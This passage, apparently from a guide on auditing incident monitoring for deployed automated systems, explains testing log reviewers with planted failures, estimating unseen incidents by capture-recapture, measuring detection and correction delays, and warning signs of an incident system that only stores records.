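The most direct test of log review is to add artificial bad sessions to the log without telling the reviewers, and see whether anyone finds them. A planted session should count as found only when someone with the authority to act has recognised the problem, so an alert that nobody opens does not count.

Suppose a tester plants 50 failures and reviewers find 40. The detection rate is 80%, but with only 50 planted failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The overall rate may also hide poor detection of one type of failure. If 30 of the planted failures were data leaks and 20 were wrong medical answers, the reviewers might have found all the leaks but only half the wrong answers.

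The people who built the detector shouldn't choose the planted failures, because they will tend to choose ones it was designed to catch. Outsiders could adapt incidents from other companies or disguise real failures from the company's own past. They could also test whether analysts notice failures that no single session reveals, for example by giving them a copy of the data with a raised error rate for one group and seeing whether the next routine check detects it.

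A tester can check the reporting route in the same way, by sending an invented complaint through the public form and following where it goes. The tester should keep a private list of planted items and remove them afterwards, so they don't distort the company's statistics or lead staff to act against a real customer. If invented reports will go to a regulator, someone there needs to know in advance.

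The speed of detection also matters, and the share of all 50 plants that the team found within a day, a week and a month is a better measure of it than the average time to detection, which Sidhu and colleagues recommend. The average can mislead because a team that found five plants within an hour and never found the others would average less than an hour.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody has found

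A company can plant artificial failures to measure how well reviewers find them. To estimate how many real incidents remain unseen, it can apply capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must contain many more fish than they have caught.

A company can treat log review and complaints as its two catches. Suppose log review finds 40 incidents, complaints reveal 30, and six incidents are in both lists. Log review therefore found six of the 30 incidents that people complained about, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of incidents in general, then its 40 are 20% of the total:

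Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The company knows about 64 of these (40 plus 30, minus the six counted twice), which leaves about 136 unseen. Because the estimate depends on an overlap of only six, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 500, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The method's main assumption, independence, is that log review is equally likely to find an incident whether or not someone complained about it. This is often untrue. The method also assumes that staff can tell when two records describe the same incident.

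| What may go wrong | Effect on the overlap | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The most obvious incidents turn up in both lists | Too large | Too low |
| A complaint leads staff to search the log for that incident | Too large | Too low |
| Log review and complaints find different kinds of incident | Too small | Too high |
| Staff fail to match two records of the same incident | Too small | Too high |

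These errors can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 12 would give a total of 100, and an overlap of three would give 400. A company can reduce the errors by counting only incidents that each route found independently, matching records by session number and making separate estimates for different kinds of incident.

Capture-recapture can't count incidents that have almost no chance of appearing in either list, such as a bank wrongly refusing a good borrower who never complains. If both routes find the same kinds of incident, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

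Comparing this estimate with the results from planted failures can reveal a problem that either test alone would miss. In these examples, reviewers found 80% of the planted failures but only about 20% of real incidents. The planted failures may have been too easy to find, or the reviewers may be searching only some of the logs, and both possibilities are worth investigating.

### Measuring delays and repeat failures

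A company should also track how long each stage takes for real incidents and whether the same failure comes back.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A misleading way to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first failure in the log until someone responsible recognises it | Starting from the first alert or complaint |
| Time to report | From then until the report reaches someone who can act | Stopping when someone submits a form |
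| Time to correct | From the report until the correction reaches, say, 95% of use | Stopping when the developer releases the update |
| Recurrence | Failures of the same kind per 100,000 uses, before and after | Comparing the number of failures without the number of uses |

Someone has to search the old logs again after each discovery to find the first failure. This may make the company look slower at detecting failures, because the problem often started earlier than anyone thought. Uncorrected incidents also belong in the figures, because without them the company's average time to correct covers only the faults it fixed.

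The number of failures can fall after a correction just because the system is used less. Suppose a fault caused 12 failures in 400,000 uses before a correction and three in 100,000 uses after it. The count fell by three quarters, but the rate stayed at three per 100,000.

Better detection can make a safer system look worse. Suppose a company's log review finds 40 incidents in one year, when tests suggest it catches 20% of them, and 90 the next year, when tests suggest it catches 60%. The number found has more than doubled, but the estimated total has fallen from 200 to 150. A regulator who judged the company by the number of incidents it reported would penalize it for improving its detection. This is a good reason to publish detection rates alongside incident counts.

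### Signs that a system only stores records

Any of the following results should worry whoever is responsible for an incident system. Several together would strongly suggest that the system stores records without helping anyone correct failures.

- Nobody can name the person who searched the logs last month or say what they found.
- Reviewers miss most planted failures, or find them only after a hint.
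- The company learns of nearly all its incidents from customers, journalists or competitors, and then finds the evidence in its own logs.
- Staff close alerts faster than anyone could read them, or the number of unread alerts grows every week.
- A monitor has been silent for months, and a known failure sent through it does not set it off.
- Nobody can link a sample of last year's decisions to what happened afterwards.
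- Reviewers have reported faults, but no correction in the past year began with one of their reports.
- Failures continue at the same rate after the company marks them as corrected.
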